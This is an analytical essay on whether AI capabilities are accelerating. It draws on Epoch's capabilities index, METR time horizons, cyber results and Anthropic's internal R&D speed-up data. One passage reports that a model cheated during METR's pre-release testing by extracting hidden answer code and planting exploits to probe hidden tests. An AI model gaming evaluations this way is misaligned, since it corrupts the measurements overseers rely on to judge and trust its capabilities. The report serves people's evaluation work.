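Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard test, and scores 73%. Let both tests have a steepness of 1, and set the old model's capability to 0. The easy test then has a difficulty of 0 and the hard test a difficulty of 2, and the new model's 73% puts its capability at 3. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy test, which it never took. This prediction is possible because the old model took both tests.

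Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If those were the two models in the example, one unit of capability would equal 6.7 points.

### What a single score assumes

Because the formula has only one capability per model, any gain counts as a gain in everything. Suppose a model scores 50% on a maths test and a law test, both with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. One successor rises to 88% in maths and stays at 50% in law, while another rises to 69% in both. The best-fitting capability for either successor is 0.8, a gain of about 5 points on Epoch's scale, so the index cannot distinguish a large gain in one field from a moderate gain in two. A benchmark that does not follow the others also tends to get a low steepness, which reduces its influence. The index therefore partly assumes that scores rise together, which is the pattern a threshold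 would produce.

Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor but finds the factor hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, it split benchmark scores into general capability and a second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

Even if one factor explained nearly all the variation between models, this would be weak evidence of a general ability. Suppose that ten skills each rise steadily from 0 to 10 over a few years, for unrelated reasons, and that each model's result on each skill varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 1. One factor would then account for about 90% of the variation, because the skills rose over the same years. A fairer test would remove the trend and check whether models that are unusually good at maths for their date also tend to be unusually good at law, which they would not in this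 example.

### The change of pace in 2024

The table lists four leading models. Epoch re-estimates the index as new results come in, so scores differ by a fraction of a point between editions.

| Date | Model | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 9 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 12 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 16 |

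The apparent continuous acceleration in the last column depends on which models one picks. o1 was well ahead of other models when it came out, so progress measured from o1 looks slow.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to all 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 a year after it, which Epoch reports as an acceleration of roughly 90%. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times and a break between March 2023 and August 2024. The analysis allows only one abrupt change in slope. Epoch did not compare this model with smooth exponential growth, and acknowledges elsewhere that real accelerations may be more continuous.

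Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later data. It tested them on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

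A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, showing no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for its conditions, which allow five attempts at working code and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch warns that other fields may not have sped up as much.

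An update by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, puts the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the older one, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch had fitted the line to record-setting models up to June 2026 and projected 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, within that interval. Opus 5 had quadrupled the best ARC-AGI-3 score in July, but on the index it was half a point above GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly below the trend.

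A lasting rise in the rate of gain is one of the five signs of a threshold. The rate rose in 2024 and has stayed nearly constant at the higher level for about two years, which looks like a move to a faster steady pace rather than a threshold followed by a runaway process.

### Time and compute as the horizontal axis

The threshold claim is about a system's scale or ability, but Epoch plots its index against the date. A bend on one axis need not be a bend on the other. Suppose the index $I$ depends on training compute $C$ through

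$$I = a + b \log_{10} C$$

and that compute grows by a factor of $10^g$ each year. The index then rises by $bg$ points a year. If developers go from tripling their compute each year to multiplying it by nine, $g$ doubles and so does the yearly gain. The curve bends when plotted against the date, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds $b$ points, as it always did.

If compute grows at a constant rate and a better training method appears, each tenfold increase in compute brings more points than before, and the curve bends upward against both time and compute. Only an upward bend against compute could be a threshold in scale, and even then a change of method would usually explain it.

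Rough estimates exist for some models. The figure for PaLM is Google's own, from the 2022 catalogue, and the others are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 114.6 |
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |

Scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute from PaLM to GPT-4, and by about 16 from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4, a small difference given the uncertainty. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 they rose by about 49 points per tenfold increase, or about 25 if GPT-5's compute was at the top of Epoch's range. Whether the rate increased after GPT-4 therefore depends on the developer. GPT-5 gained far more than its extra compute would have added at the old rate, but the estimates leave out the compute it uses when answering.

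Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. The reasoning model R1 is the earlier model V3 with additional reinforcement learning, which Epoch estimates added about 18% to V3's training compute. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, 6.6 points above V3's 133.1. That gain is about a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models, and it came from a change in training method with little increase in scale.

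Reasoning models probably caused much of the acceleration, but Epoch cautions that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models wrote out reasoning before answering and used more compute on each answer. The timing also fits poorly, since Epoch's best estimate for the break is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Between April and October 2024, the best score among non-reasoning models rose from 127.3 to 134.1, a rate of nearly 13 points a year. Something else must have contributed, unless those few scores, which have wide margins of error, are misleading.

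How long the pace can last depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that if reinforcement learning is responsible, progress depends on how fast developers can keep scaling it, which they can probably do for not much more than another year. It also notes Toby Ord's view that the main driver was using more compute on each answer. If Ord is right, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace. A system past a generality threshold would not be expected to slow down for that reason.

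A plot of the index against compute would have gaps at both ends, because few developers publish the compute behind their closed models, and scores for small models are patchy since Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier ones. Loss could replace compute as the axis, since Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes get similar scores when their loss is the same. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same.

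### METR's time horizons

METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where two hours is midway between those lengths. The two hours refer to the time people need, not to how long the model can work, and the model may finish such a task in minutes.

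The doubling time follows from any two models. If the horizon grows from $h_1$ to $h_2$ over a period $t$, it is

$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2 (h_2/h_1)}$$

In the METR figures that Epoch AI compiled, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, o1-preview 22 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, 162 minutes. By these figures, the horizon doubled every 8.8 months between GPT-4 and o1-preview and every 5 months between o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Epoch fitted a trend to all the record-setting models and found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

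This seems to be only partly independent confirmation of the change in the index, because both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers. Better training on such tasks would raise both, whether or not performance on other tasks improved.

Time horizons are a poor guide to progress in 2026, when any new change of pace would have to show up, partly because their margins of error are wide. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 348 minutes, a range equal to eleven months of progress if time horizons double every five months.

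The shortage of long tasks makes this uncertainty greater for stronger models. Suppose that METR has ten 16-hour tasks and that a model's true horizon is 16 hours. By luck alone, the model may solve as few as two or as many as eight. With the curve from the earlier example, those results would imply horizons of 4 hours and 64 hours. A model that solves nearly every task has no measurable horizon, because its success rate stays above 50% throughout the range of the test.

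Cheating creates a third problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. METR's estimate of the horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

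For example, suppose a model attempts twelve 16-hour tasks. It solves six honestly, solves three by cheating, and fails three. If METR counts the cheated tasks as failures, the success rate is 50%. If it excludes them, the rate is 67%, and if it counts them as successes, 75%. On the same curve as before, the horizon would be 16, 32 or 48 hours, respectively. Each choice is defensible, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly. But the difference between the shortest and longest horizons is more than half a year of progress at the recent pace.

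METR published a new set of evaluations in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success takes judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A general ability should have carried over better from coding to judgement, although gains in judgement may come later.

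### Cyber ability ahead of the general trend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the models' results on cyber tasks in 2026 were above the earlier trend, while the general index was not. There are signs of this outside the laboratory too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws autonomously. Part of the increase may be due to more searching, since a company with a new tool will run it over old code.

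An index of 41 benchmarks can easily miss a dramatic acceleration in one dangerous field. If every benchmark had equal influence and three cyber benchmarks jumped by the equivalent of 30 points while the rest stayed on trend, the index would rise about 2 points above trend, well within the prediction interval for a single new model. For the threshold debate, though, such a divergence counts against the idea that different abilities accelerate at the same time.

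### Steady or accelerating at the end of 2026

Epoch's public figures support the view that progress has been steady, following a straight line since September 2024. OpenAI's figures are only a little higher. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures, says that frontier progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

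The evidence for a new acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index with internal benchmarks added. In Anthropic's first analysis, in spring 2026, the size of the acceleration depended heavily on where the break in the trend was placed. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With a break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The difference arose because Mythos Preview was almost the only model after the second break, and it was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line. The next public model, Opus 4.7, was 1 point above that line.

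A firmer estimate came later from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Without the newest models, the estimate was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

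Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Epoch's public scores also give a ratio of 1.4. The record rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from there to GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the trend line, and starting from a low point exaggerates the later rate. METR likewise warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

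METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If that is right, Anthropic's curve bends when plotted against compute as well as against time, as it would after a threshold. But METR has a different explanation. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's staff using AI in their research, which is the feedback loop that Soares sets aside.

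Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised an analysis by the company.

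Mowshowitz reads the report as strong evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR is more cautious. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

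Revenue is a third measure of capability. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with nine times the revenue of one growing 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The trend in record benchmark scores can steepen in the same way when a developer that was always improving faster overtakes the leader.

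In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks themselves are misleading. He says that tests with automatic pass/fail scoring favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

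OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers hand over harder work as models improve.

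Epoch's staff saw a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's everyday work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
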